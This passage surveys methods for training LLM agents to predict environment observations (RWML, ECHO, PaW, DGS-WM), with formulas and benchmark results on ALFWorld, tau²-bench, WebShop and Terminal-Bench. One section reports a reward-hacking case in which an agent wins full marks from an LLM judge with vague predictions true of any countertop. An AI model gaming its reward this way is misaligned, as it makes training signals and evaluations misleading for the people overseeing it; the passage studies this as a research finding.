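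The hardest problem for any selective target is deciding what matters before the agent knows how to do the task. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to the best path, and their cart-pole agent learned from less data. But they had to know the best path in advance, which they acknowledge makes the method impractical in general. AAWM avoids this requirement by having the agent write questions for the targets to answer, though a weak agent may not write useful ones. The agent also writes them only once, before training begins, so by the end the targets may cover things it learned long ago. Cai and colleagues suggest repeating the questions after each round, which would mean writing all the targets again.

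## Can prediction be rewarded for meaning instead of exact wording?

Researchers can stop an agent from spending effort on details of wording by rewriting observations before training, or by leaving them unchanged and changing how training scores predictions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (Xiao Yu and colleagues, February 2026) takes the second approach. In Reinforcement World Model Learning (RWML), the agent writes a prediction in its own words and earns a reward if the meaning is close enough to that of the real observation. The method uses no demonstrations or task reward, and the agent later uses the same weights to choose its actions.

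Suppose the agent was likely to predict "You are now at countertop 1." but the environment returns "You arrive at countertop 1." Token-level training raises the probability of the environment's wording at the expense of the agent's, although both mean the same thing. Under RWML, either sentence could earn the full reward.

### From a prediction to a reward

The model reads the history and a possible action, reasons in writing about what the action will do, and then writes its prediction $\hat{o}_{t+1}$. A separate embedding model $E$ converts the prediction and the real observation into vectors (lists of numbers), giving similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. The distance between them is

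$$d(\hat{o}_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{o}_{t+1}),\, E(o_{t+1})\big),$$

and the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(\hat{o}_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) < \tau_d, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In ALFWorld the threshold $\tau_d$ is 0.2, so a prediction passes if the cosine is above 0.8. The researchers warn that a threshold above 0.5 would let generic descriptions pass, while one below 0.1 would nearly require an exact match.

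GRPO then trains the model on these rewards. For each transition, the model writes a group of predictions, eight in ALFWorld. If two of the eight pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, as in the earlier example with one success in four.

Training makes the two successful attempts more likely, including their reasoning. This lets the model learn reasoning even though a recorded transition contains only the right observation and no reasoning to copy.

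A successful prediction counts for more when successes are rare. If only one prediction in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65. If seven pass, each of those seven gets 0.38, and if all eight pass, every advantage is zero. The model would therefore learn almost nothing from a transition it already predicts well.

### Why easy samples can ruin training

The researchers first filter the data to save training for harder cases. In ALFWorld, the untrained agent attempted 2,048 tasks three times each. Some cleaning left 21,011 transitions for training and 2,288 for validation. The filter has three steps.

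1. Fine-tune a second copy of the model on the validation transitions so that it can predict observations.
2. Have this copy make ten predictions for each training transition.
3. Mark the transition as easy if the average reward is above a set level, and keep only one in ten of the easy ones.

The paper describes easy samples as those the copy predicts consistently well, but the success rate only has to exceed zero, so one success in ten attempts is enough. The filter does count successes more strictly, though, with a distance threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.2. It marked roughly 30% of the data as easy, and 15,813 transitions remained after filtering.

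This matters most for a weak agent. In ALFWorld, 43.2% of the actions that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model took were invalid when it took them. A model could predict the outcomes of nearly all of these by always answering "Nothing happens.", without learning anything about the house. Training without the filter lowered the agent's success rate from 13.0% to 2.9%.

They then repeated the test with rollouts from a script that never takes an invalid action. These are the success rates on familiar tasks, where the untrained agent scored 16.2%.

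| Source of rollouts | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 34.4 | 3.1 |
| Script with no invalid actions | 26.5 | 22.0 |

The collapse disappeared with clean data, so it was caused by the large number of invalid actions, not the training method. The agent still did better with its own filtered rollouts than with the clean ones, possibly because its own covered the situations it tends to get into, including some of its mistakes.

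### Customers and databases

The customer-service benchmark tau²-bench has only 178 training tasks, and the researchers ran the agent on each one six times. About 40% of the observations it learned to predict were messages from the simulated customer, and 60% were responses from tools. Neither is fully predictable, so the researchers put the customer's basic details in the prompt and replaced the values in database results with a list of fields and data types. The agent has to predict that a lookup will return a name and a customer number, but not which ones.

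A customer might reply to the same question in many ways, so the distance threshold for customer messages is looser, at 0.4. For tool responses, the researchers used ROUGE-L instead of embeddings. ROUGE-L scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. They chose it because a missing field can change the meaning of a tool response while barely changing its embedding.

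For structured text, rewarding the wording worked better than rewarding the meaning. The agent trained using embeddings for everything completed 34.7% of tasks, compared with 38.8% for the mixed reward and 31.9% without training. After further training on the task reward, the embedding-only version scored 40.2% and the mixed-reward version scored 43.7%.

The choice of embedding model mattered less. With the mixed reward, two models with 8 billion parameters gave 38.8% and 38.5%, and one with 4 billion gave 37.0%.

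### Results with and without a task reward

The table gives average success rates over three runs for the 7B Qwen 2.5 model trained on ALFWorld and the newer Qwen3-8B trained on tau²-bench. "Token-level prediction" is supervised fine-tuning on the same filtered transitions as RWML. The task reward stage uses GRPO.

| Training | ALFWorld | tau²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Token-level prediction | 2.8 | 27.9 |
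| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Token-level prediction, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

The RWML agent more than doubled its success rate on ALFWorld without receiving any signal about whether it had completed a task. It came close to the 34.4% that the researchers got by fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts, a method that needs a task reward to identify those attempts. On tau²-bench, it did about as well as the agent trained on the task reward.

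On ALFWorld, by contrast, most of the improvement comes from training on the task reward. Starting from RWML still added 6.9 points, with a larger gain on unfamiliar tasks (79.2% to 90.1%) than on familiar ones (82.1% to 86.7%). The final agent also beat the researchers' own versions of the Early Experience methods, which had expert demonstrations. Training in two stages takes longer, but the agent that started with token-level prediction also had an extra stage and gained nothing from it on ALFWorld.

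Another test on tau²-bench used the benchmark's official rules, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer and up to 100 steps per task instead of 30. RWML alone scored 45.3%, compared with 38.0% for training on the task reward alone. Adding the task reward after RWML raised the score by only 0.7 points. One possible reason for these results is that GPT-4.1 had played the customer in half of the RWML rollouts, while training on the task reward used a Qwen model as the customer.

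### The collapse of token-level training

Training on token-level prediction cut the ALFWorld success rate from 13.0% to 2.8%. The model had learned to leave its reasoning blank and write what the environment would return, and it had no further training on how to act. Cai and colleagues saw a similar drop on ALFWorld when they followed prediction training with only a little imitation training. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents much more imitation training, and those agents improved.

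Here, training on the task reward restored the agent's ability to act and raised its score to 80.4%. Training on the task reward alone reached 81.0%, so prediction had no lasting benefit. On tau²-bench, the token-level agent scored 2.3 points higher than the agent trained only on the task reward, but this difference is smaller than the variation between its runs.

RWML's advantage over token-level prediction may not come only from rewarding meaning instead of exact wording, because the model also trains on text it wrote itself and practises reasoning before it answers. The researchers doubt that the missing reasoning explains the damage from token-level training, since that training hurt both Qwen 2.5, which is not a specialized reasoning model, and Qwen3, which is more used to reasoning. They did not try GRPO with a reward for exact wording on ALFWorld, which would have shown how much the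 embeddings contribute. The ROUGE-L result suggests that reinforcement learning can work well with a reward for wording, at least for tool responses.

### Better predictions and fewer invalid actions

RWML improved predictions on transitions the model had not seen. The share that earned the reward rose from 16.8% to 76.2% in ALFWorld and from 18.9% to 73.8% in tau²-bench. The model had trained on that same reward, so two people also judged 100 predictions per model in each benchmark, without knowing which model had written them. They counted a prediction as correct only if it contained everything critical to the task. By this standard, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% in ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% in tau²-bench.

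The human scores are lower than the reward-based ones. If the samples are comparable, at least one in eight of the rewarded ALFWorld predictions omitted or misstated something the task needed.

The agents also wasted fewer actions. On tau²-bench, the share of invalid tool calls, such as those to made-up tools or with incorrect arguments, fell from 24.90% to 8.84%. On ALFWorld, invalid actions and unproductive ones like "look" fell from 59.30% to 39.45% of all actions. The agents had been trained only to predict what follows such actions, with no reward for avoiding them.

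To check whether the gains came from prediction, the researchers trained a control model on the same data for the same time but rewarded it only for well-formed output. It scored 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on tau²-bench, barely above the untrained models. This rules out practice with the format as the main cause, but it is a weak control for the effects of GRPO itself, because once all the outputs in a group are well formed, every advantage is zero and the model has little left to learn from. When Che and colleagues re-ran RWML on ALFWorld, even random rewards produced most of the gain.

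### How a model gamed the judge

A language model could score the predictions instead of an embedding model, and might be expected to judge their meaning better. The researchers tried this with Qwen3-235B, which is far larger than the models they were training. They tested one version of the judge that gave scores anywhere from 0 to 1 and another that gave only 0 or 1.

| Reward | ALFWorld | tau²-bench |
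|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 3.6 | 33.7 |
| Judge, 0 or 1 | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| RWML's usual reward | 32.6 | 38.8 |

Neither judge worked nearly as well as RWML's usual reward, and on ALFWorld partial scores did serious harm. In one example, an agent about to go to a countertop predicted that the next observation "will describe the contents of countertop 1" or mention anything special about it. The real observation was a list of objects, including an apple, some bread and two knives. The judge gave the prediction full marks, even though its instructions required all the important information about the task. The prediction is true of any countertop, so repeating it would earn the agent rewards without teaching it where anything is.

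This trick works less well with an embedding model, because a general sentence about a countertop is usually embedded some distance from a list of particular objects. The all-or-nothing threshold also helps, because a vague answer earns no partial credit.

### What the model forgets

Training a model to predict one environment can make it worse at unrelated tasks. These are the 7B Qwen 2.5 model's scores on six general benchmarks before and after it trained on ALFWorld transitions.

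| Benchmark | Before | After token-level prediction | After RWML |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 77.3 | 67.2 | 74.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.3 | 68.4 | 69.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 75.4 | 71.6 | 75.4 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32.8 | 25.3 | 28.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 19.2 | 15.4 | 16.5 |

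The average loss was 4.9 points after token-level prediction and 1.9 after RWML. Qwen3-8B lost less when trained on tau²-bench, averaging 1.3 points with token-level prediction and 0.5 with RWML. RWML reduces forgetting but does not prevent it, and the 4-point drop in graduate-level science is a real loss for an agent that has only learned about household objects.

Other research on fine-tuning is consistent with this. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning across several tasks and models. *RL's Razor* (2025) offers an explanation, finding that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model's output probabilities on the new task from the original model's. Reinforcement learning moves them less for the same improvement because the model learns from answers it was already fairly likely to give. Token-level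 prediction trains the model to produce text it would rarely have written.

Yu and colleagues also measured the share of weights in each layer that changed by more than 0.1% of their size. Token-level prediction changed a larger share than RWML throughout the network, and the difference persisted after training on the task reward. An agent trained with RWML and then on the task reward ended up with about as many changed weights as one trained only on the task reward. However, token-level training used twice the learning rate of RWML ($2 \times 10^{-6}$ against $1 \times 10^{-6}$), which may explain its larger changes and perhaps some of the forgetting.

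### Small differences that decide the task

Li and colleagues note in their survey that a reward based on matching text can't distinguish a harmless rewording from a factual error. Comparing embeddings penalizes rewording less, but it can miss the error. In one of RWML's ALFWorld examples, the task is to put a knife on a side table, and the agent considers going to a countertop. It predicts that it will find a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork there. The countertop actually holds forks, a spoon, bottles and two butter knives. The prediction describes a kitchen counter fairly well, but ALFWorld treats a knife and a butter knife as different objects, so an agent that relied on it would make a wasted trip.

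*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) measured this weakness on 8,327 passages, pairing each with a near-copy that contained one false fact and a faithful rewrite in a different style. One false copy changed the magnesium surface in a physics abstract to beryllium. An embedding model with 80 million parameters placed the false copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite was 99.58% of the time. The average cosine was 0.992 for the false copies and 0.827 for the rewrites, so both would typically pass RWML's ALFWorld threshold. The test is hard because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, and RWML's embedding model is a hundred times larger than the one tested. But *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example that length doesn't explain. Adding "very well" to a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating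 the sentence gave 0.98.

RWML also gives the same reward for predicting an outcome whether or not it matters to the task. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* points out that heating a mug may produce only a brief confirmation but satisfy a condition of the task, while opening a cabinet may reveal a long list of irrelevant objects.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, propose a reward that depends on what an agent would do next. They compared two damaged versions of WebShop pages, one missing the product the agent needed and the other missing products it did not need. BERTScore, which compares texts through the embeddings of their words, rated the first version higher (0.974 against 0.859), and so did GPT-4o as a judge. Their alternative uses a fixed reference agent and the next action $a^*$ from a recorded trajectory:

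$$R = -\big|\,\bar{\ell}(a^* \mid h, \hat{o}) - \bar{\ell}(a^* \mid h, o)\,\big|,$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token that the reference agent gives to the action after reading the predicted or the real page. Suppose the next action is to click on a product, and the reference agent gives each token a probability of 0.8 with the real page. If the prediction leaves the product out and the probability falls to 0.2, the reward is $-|\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.8| \approx -1.39$. Leaving out a product that nobody wants would hardly change it.

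Huang and colleagues used this reward to train a separate simulator, starting from one that had learned by token-level prediction. Of the WebShop tasks that a Qwen3-8B agent could solve in the real shop, 34.5% were solved when the agent's actions in the original simulator were replayed there, compared with 48.3% for the retrained simulator and 31.0% for one rewarded for word overlap. However, Qwen3-8B was also the reference agent, and the retrained simulator reached only 34.5% and 37.9% with two other reference models. The method also needs recordings of sensible next actions, which RWML does not need, and they did not test whether a policy trained on this reward acts better.

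### Weak models gain less

The 7B Qwen 2.5 model improved little with RWML on tau²-bench, although it gained 19.6 points on ALFWorld. Qwen3-8B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained much more on tau²-bench and approached the score of the untrained Qwen3-235B. The researchers conclude that a model needs enough reasoning ability to use what it has learned. The ALFWorld result suggests that the amount needed depends on the task.

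A small test on Terminal-Bench 2.0 supports this. Terminal output can be long, so the researchers kept only the first and last 50 tokens of any response longer than 128 tokens. After RWML, Qwen3-8B made errors in 31.6% of its tool calls, down from 41.8%, but its success rate rose only from 3.1% to 5.6%. The model had become better at using the terminal, but most of the tasks also require understanding large codebases and writing complex programs, which it could not do.

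## Can the agent learn to predict while it is learning the task?

The methods so far teach prediction in a separate stage, before the agent trains on the task reward. But the rollouts from reinforcement learning already contain the data that prediction needs. In 2026, several groups began adding a prediction loss to reinforcement learning itself:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}}(\theta).$$

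Both terms update the policy's weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much prediction counts.

### Two losses on one transcript

Reinforcement learning normally leaves observation tokens out of the loss because the policy did not write them, so it should get neither credit nor blame for them (*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026). In the earlier GRPO example, one attempt in four succeeded and each failure got an advantage of −0.58. Applying that advantage to the observations in a failed attempt would make the model less likely to predict what actually happened. *Selective Rollout* (2026) adds that training on observations can be unstable, because unexpected text from the environment produces very large gradients.

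A prediction loss avoids the problem of misplaced blame by treating every observation as correct, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Wolfe, in *Agentic World Models*, shows that both losses then fit into one sum. Leaving out GRPO's clipping, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is a token of the transcript and $w_i$ is its weight. An action token's weight is its advantage, an observation token's weight is $\lambda$, and the text of the task has a weight of zero. The table shows the weights for a failed attempt at the cloth task, with $\lambda = 0.05$.

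| Part of the transcript | Weight | What the model can read when it predicts this part |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 0 | Not trained |
| Action: go to the sink | −0.58 | The task |
| Observation: arrival at the sink | +0.05 | The task and the action above |
| Action: clean the cloth | −0.58 | Everything above |
| Observation: the cloth is clean | +0.05 | Everything above |

The last column follows from causal attention, which lets a language model use only earlier tokens to predict the next one. The report that the cloth is clean comes after the cleaning action, so it can't affect the probability of that action. The agent first sees the report when it chooses its next action, as in ordinary use.

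The model already has to process the whole transcript to compute the action probabilities, so computing the probabilities of the observation tokens as well adds almost no computation. If all four attempts fail, every −0.58 in the table becomes zero, and the agent learns only from the observations.

### ECHO: predicting raw terminal output

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) applied the joint loss to agents that work in a command-line terminal. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model often succeeded in fewer than 15% of its attempts, so GRPO had few successes to learn from. But the failed attempts still contained many file listings, error messages and test results.

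ECHO (Environment Cross-entropy Hybrid Objective) adds a plain cross-entropy loss on the raw terminal output, divided by the total length of the observations. This loss leaves out only the warnings that the program running the agent inserts when a command is badly formatted. The warnings have fixed wording, and the model memorized them within about 60 training steps. The loss on real terminal output levelled off at 0.05 to 0.10 per token, so the model still had something to learn from it.

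The researchers tried seven values of $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.2, and 0.01 to 0.05 worked. With smaller values, the reinforcement learning term outweighed the prediction term. At 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some agents collapsed into producing predictable but useless output. The loss takes the recorded commands as given, so it does not directly reward an agent for choosing predictable ones. A likelier cause is that large prediction updates damaged the agent's ability to act. The main text gives $\lambda = 0.05$ for all reported experiments, though an appendix lists 0.02 for the model that had first learned from expert demonstrations.

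The agents trained on 8,770 terminal tasks that GPT-5 had solved at least once in 16 tries. They made 16 attempts at each task, with up to 16 turns per attempt, and earned a reward of 1 if the final tests passed. Each cell below gives the success rate before reinforcement learning, after GRPO and after ECHO.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after expert demonstrations | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
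| 100 held-out training tasks | 34.2 / 54.9 / 63.7 | 38.5 / 63.5 / 73.1 | 35.3 / 60.3 / 65.0 |
| 71 development tasks | 7.0 / 16.2 / 18.9 | 10.7 / 18.8 / 22.7 | 12.1 / 17.9 / 19.8 |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite (100 tasks) | 4.9 / 9.5 / 11.4 | 6.0 / 11.6 / 12.9 | 5.7 / 9.8 / 15.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 1.6 / 2.7 / 5.2 | 5.6 / 7.6 / 7.9 | 4.3 / 5.2 / 10.8 |

ECHO beat GRPO in all twelve comparisons. The paper's headline result is that ECHO roughly doubled the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the number of successes was small. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the 8B model succeeded 12 times with GRPO and 23 times with ECHO, while the 14B model went from 23 successes to 48. The model that had learned from demonstrations went from 34 to 35. The researchers estimate the standard error of these scores at about 1.5 points, so the 8B model's gain of 2.5 points could be partly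 chance. The 14B model's gain of 5.6 points is more convincing, as are the 8B models' gains of 9 to 10 points on the held-out tasks.

The 8B agent also learned faster. It took 240 steps to pass plain GRPO's best combined score on the three smaller benchmarks, which GRPO took 460 steps to reach. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it ran out of time in 9.0% of attempts, compared with 19.8% for the GRPO agent. The 14B agent learned no faster than its GRPO counterpart and ran out of time slightly more often, even though it solved twice as many tasks.

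To check that ECHO had improved prediction, Shrivastava and colleagues measured the loss on terminal output in 2,168 rollouts by a different agent, Qwen3-32B. For the 8B model, ECHO lowered the loss per token from 0.29 to 0.07 on the held-out tasks and from 0.46 to 0.32 on the development tasks. GRPO alone hardly changed the loss, although it made the agents much better at the tasks.

ECHO can partly replace expert demonstrations. An 8B agent trained with ECHO and no demonstrations scored 63.7% on the held-out tasks, matching the 63.5% of an agent that had learned from about 15,000 demonstrations and then trained with GRPO. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, ECHO without demonstrations closed half the gap between GRPO with and without them. The researchers suggest that prediction teaches an agent how a terminal responds, while demonstrations also teach strategy, such as what to try first and when to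 stop. The highest held-out score in the table, 73.1%, came from combining ECHO with demonstrations.

### Learning from observations alone

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested whether prediction could improve an agent without any reward. They took their strongest 8B ECHO agent, switched off the GRPO term and continued training for up to 100 steps on the observations from its own attempts. Success rose by 3.8 points on the held-out tasks, 5.2 points on the development tasks and 10.0 points on an unfamiliar set of Python scripting tasks, where the agent began at about 11%. It fell by 3.9 points on TBLite.

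For the three sets of less familiar tasks, the researchers kept only rollouts in which every command was valid. Without this filter, the agent spent much of its training predicting the results of malformed commands and unproductive loops. The researchers suspect that Python tasks suit the method because an error message often directly shows what needs fixing, whereas TBLite depends more on files and settings that the terminal does not display.

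These figures are somewhat flattering because they show the best result during the extra training, and knowing when to stop would require scored tasks. The agent had also already trained with a reward for 500 steps. Prime Intellect's *True Agents Model the World* (2026) reports that in early tests with a 4B model, training on observations alone clearly made the agent worse at its tasks. The company, which develops software for training agents, advises against ever setting the reinforcement learning loss to zero.

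### PaW: limiting the effect of unpredictable text

Soon after ECHO, Lu and colleagues published PaW (Policy and World modeling), which they tested on household tasks, web shopping and search. Observations in these environments contain many details that an agent cannot predict, such as the product code B07DKGJR74 on a WebShop page. PaW uses three methods to keep such details from dominating training.

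To begin with, it trains on only three quarters of the transitions, chosen by how uncertain the agent was about its action. The measure is the average negative log-probability of the action's tokens:

$$H(a_t \mid h_t) = -\frac{1}{|a_t|}\sum_i \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(i)} \mid h_t, a_t^{(<i)}\big).$$

An action whose tokens each had a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, while one whose tokens each had a probability of 0.99 scores 0.01. PaW drops the lowest-scoring quarter of actions, because an agent that always makes the same move in a given situation has usually seen the result many times. All actions still count towards the reinforcement learning loss.

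PaW also replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on absolute error. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, its cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p$ and its absolute error is $1-p$. Training changes $p$ through the token's score $z$ before the softmax, where $\partial p/\partial z = p(1-p)$. The sizes of the two gradients are therefore

$$\left|\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z}\right| = \frac{1}{p}\,p(1-p) = 1-p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left|\frac{\partial(1-p)}{\partial z}\right| = p(1-p).$$

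Absolute error gives almost no gradient on the tokens the model finds least likely, where the gradient of cross-entropy is largest. PaW then clips the loss by ignoring any token whose probability is already above 0.2, to keep the model from memorizing exact wording.

| Probability of the correct token | Cross-entropy gradient | Absolute-error gradient | PaW's gradient after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
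| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The agent might assign a probability of 0.02 to a product code and 0.15 to a word it is beginning to expect. Cross-entropy pushes slightly harder on the product code, while PaW pushes about 6.5 times harder on the word than on the code.

This assumes that very unlikely tokens are mostly noise. Lu and colleagues checked the assumption on about 37,000 tokens from WebShop observations. In a sample of 1,000 of the least likely tokens, 81% belonged to surface details, mainly product codes, and only 0.2% carried information critical to the task. Tokens just above the 0.2 cut-off were also mostly codes, numbers and prices. The agent may need a price to tell whether a product fits the budget, but it can read the price on the page without having predicted it.

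Finally, PaW gives prediction less weight as the agent improves. For each group of attempts $g$ at the same task, the weight is

$$\lambda_g = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\bar{R}_g}{R_{\max}}\right),$$

where $\bar{R}_g$ is the group's average reward and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If two attempts in eight succeed, the weight is about 0.75. It is about 1 when all eight fail, which is when GRPO has nothing to learn from, and zero when all eight succeed.

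### What PaW adds to reinforcement learning

Lu and colleagues added PaW to GRPO and to GIGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps. These are the success rates without and with PaW, averaged over three training runs.

| Qwen 2.5 model and algorithm | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 70.0 → 77.9 | 60.6 → 68.6 |
| 1.5B, GIGPO | 87.6 → 90.4 | 66.2 → 75.3 |
| 7B, GRPO | 77.6 → 80.6 | 66.5 → 70.5 |
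| 7B, GIGPO | 90.8 → 91.8 | 73.8 → 76.7 |

PaW improved every average score, but it helped the larger model less. With GRPO on ALFWorld, the 7B model gained 3 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 5.2 points between runs without PaW. The 1.5B model improved most on tasks that require placing two objects, where its success rate rose from 47.8% to 69.6%. It gained only 1.3 points on simple pick-and-place tasks. In search-based question answering, PaW added about 1 point to GRPO with both the 3B and 7B models.

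On ALFWorld, PaW added only 10.7 seconds (2.1%) to a training step of about 505 seconds and used about 2% more memory.

The biggest gain came where GRPO had almost completely failed. A Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters reached only 4.0% on WebShop with GRPO, because it rarely earned a reward. With PaW it reached 62.2%. The prediction loss kept changing the model during the early failures, and after some steps the model began to complete purchases, which gave GRPO successes to reinforce. PaW is most valuable when no demonstrations are available, because demonstrations can also get an agent past the early failures. Zhang and colleagues' imitation-trained version of the same model reached 82.0% on WebShop after GRPO, although the two studies' training settings differ.

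Some of what the agent learned carried over to other settings. After training on ALFWorld, the 1.5B model completed 76.3% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms with PaW and 66.7% without it. In WebShop, which it had not trained on, it completed 10.8% of tasks with PaW and 5.7% without it. The untrained model completed 5.2%, so GRPO training on household tasks without PaW had barely helped with shopping.

PaW also improved the agent's predictions. In 256 unfamiliar ALFWorld situations, each model had to pick the true observation from eight options. The wrong options were the results of other actions from the same state. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The untrained model scored 28%, the GRPO agent 22% and the PaW agent 42%. PaW taught the agent something about the effects of particular actions, but the agent still chose wrongly more than half the time.

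### Training on the wrong outcomes

The extra training might help for reasons other than learning what actions do, such as practice with the environment's vocabulary. Lu and colleagues tested this with the 1.5B model and GRPO. In one version they shuffled the observations, so the agent learned to predict the outcomes of other actions. In another they replaced the observations with random tokens.

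| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO with PaW | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| PaW with shuffled observations | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| PaW with random tokens | 69.8 | 60.8 |

Shuffling removed most of PaW's gain, which suggests that the agent has to see which outcome followed which action. The random tokens are a weak test because a model gives a random token a probability close to zero, and PaW's loss hardly trains on such tokens. The agent in that test was therefore almost the same as one trained with plain GRPO. The shuffled observations are a fairer comparison because they are real text with plenty of learnable wording. The ALFWorld result differs from that of Che and colleagues, whose agents kept most of the benefit with mismatched outcomes.

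### Why cross-entropy worked for ECHO but not for PaW

Lu and colleagues also tried PaW with ordinary cross-entropy. The 1.5B model's score fell to 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, 1.5 and 3.4 points below plain GRPO. ECHO also uses cross-entropy, but it beat GRPO. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the shortfalls are smaller than the standard deviations of GRPO's own scores between runs, which were 4.2 and 4.6 points. However, the model scored 9 to 11 points lower with cross-entropy than with PaW's usual loss, and that gap still needs explaining.

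Later tests of cross-entropy help narrow down the cause. Ran and colleagues used ECHO as a baseline on shopping tasks and on questions that take several searches to answer. Prime Intellect used it to train agents to write code in Forth, an uncommon programming language.

| Test of cross-entropy | Environment | Model | Weight $\lambda$ | Change from plain reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
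| Shrivastava and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3-8B, 14B | 0.05 | +2.5, +5.6 |
| Lu and colleagues | ALFWorld, WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Near 1, falling as reward rises | −1.5, −3.4 |
| Ran and colleagues | WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, 8B | 0.02 | +2.6, +1.2 |
| Ran and colleagues | Multi-search questions | Qwen3-1.7B, 8B | 0.02 | −1.2, +2.4 |
| Prime Intellect | Forth programming | GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 0.05 | Collapse after about 50 steps |
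| Prime Intellect | Forth programming | GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 0.005 | Better for most of about 500 steps, then worse |

The largest difference between the conflicting results is the weight given to cross-entropy. Early in training, when nearly every attempt fails, PaW's weight is close to 1, twenty times ECHO's, and it still averages 0.4 when 60% of attempts succeed. The environment alone can't explain the conflict, because cross-entropy helped on WebShop when Ran and colleagues gave it a small weight. Model size can't either, because one of the models it helped there had only 1.7 billion parameters.

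The effect is greatest on the least predictable text. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the weighted gradient of cross-entropy is $0.05 \times 0.98 = 0.049$ in ECHO and $1 \times 0.98 = 0.98$ in PaW's early training. PaW's usual loss, also with a weight of 1, gives 0.0196, so replacing it with cross-entropy made the gradient on product codes about fifty times larger. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the papers also scale their reinforcement learning losses differently.

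So the most likely explanation is that Lu and colleagues gave cross-entropy too much weight for such noisy text. Repeating their WebShop experiment with a weight between 0.01 and 0.05 would test this, but neither paper reports doing so. For now, PaW's results show that clipped absolute error works with a large weight, but not that it works better than a well-tuned cross-entropy loss.

Cross-entropy can hurt training even at a small weight. At 0.02, it still hurt the 1.7B model on multi-search questions, perhaps because a small model has less capacity to spare for retrieved passages it can't predict. Prime Intellect's results also show that no single weight suits every model. A weight of 0.05 ruined GLM-4.5-Air's training in the Forth environment, yet a 4B Qwen model trained successfully there at both 0.05 and 1. The two models were trained with different optimizers, which may account for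 some of the difference.

### Predicting or memorizing

Even with a suitable weight, an agent that trains on the same tasks repeatedly may memorize the observations. Prime Intellect compared the Forth environment, where outputs follow from the code, with one where the agent answers questions by searching the web. In the web environment, prediction with a weight of 0.05 at first improved performance on new questions. But that performance crashed after almost 600 steps, about one pass through the training questions, while the training reward was still rising. In Forth, the 4B model did not decline this way even after more than 38 passes, as long as it predicted only the results of submitting and running code. When it also learned to predict pages of the language's documentation, one long run collapsed after about 600 steps.

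GLM-4.5-Air's decline came after almost ten passes through the training problems, and Prime Intellect can't say whether memorization caused it. The company suggests using the prediction loss for only the first few hundred steps, or only on outputs the model still predicts badly.

Skills learned in Forth did not always transfer. Learning to predict Forth's outputs consistently made the 4B model better at the word game Wordle, but in another environment, which requires many different tools, the model did worse in most runs than the agent trained only on rewards. Despite these mixed results, Microsoft has added ECHO to OpenEnv, an open standard for training environments, and Prime Intellect's *prime-rl gets an Algorithms layer* announces it as one of six algorithms built into the company's training software.

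### DGS-WM: choosing which parts of an observation to predict

PaW leaves out some transitions and gives less weight to unlikely tokens, but it doesn't account for whether a piece of text matters to the task. Ran and colleagues' Decision-Guided Selective World Modeling (DGS-WM) does, by predicting only the parts of an observation that support what the agent did next.

It splits each observation into units, such as the sentences of a retrieved passage or the product listings on a shopping page. It then shows the agent one unit at a time in place of the full observation, and measures how likely the agent would be to give the response $u_{t+1}$ that it actually gave:

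$$s_j = \frac{1}{|u_{t+1}|}\log \pi_{\bar\theta}(u_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, c_j).$$

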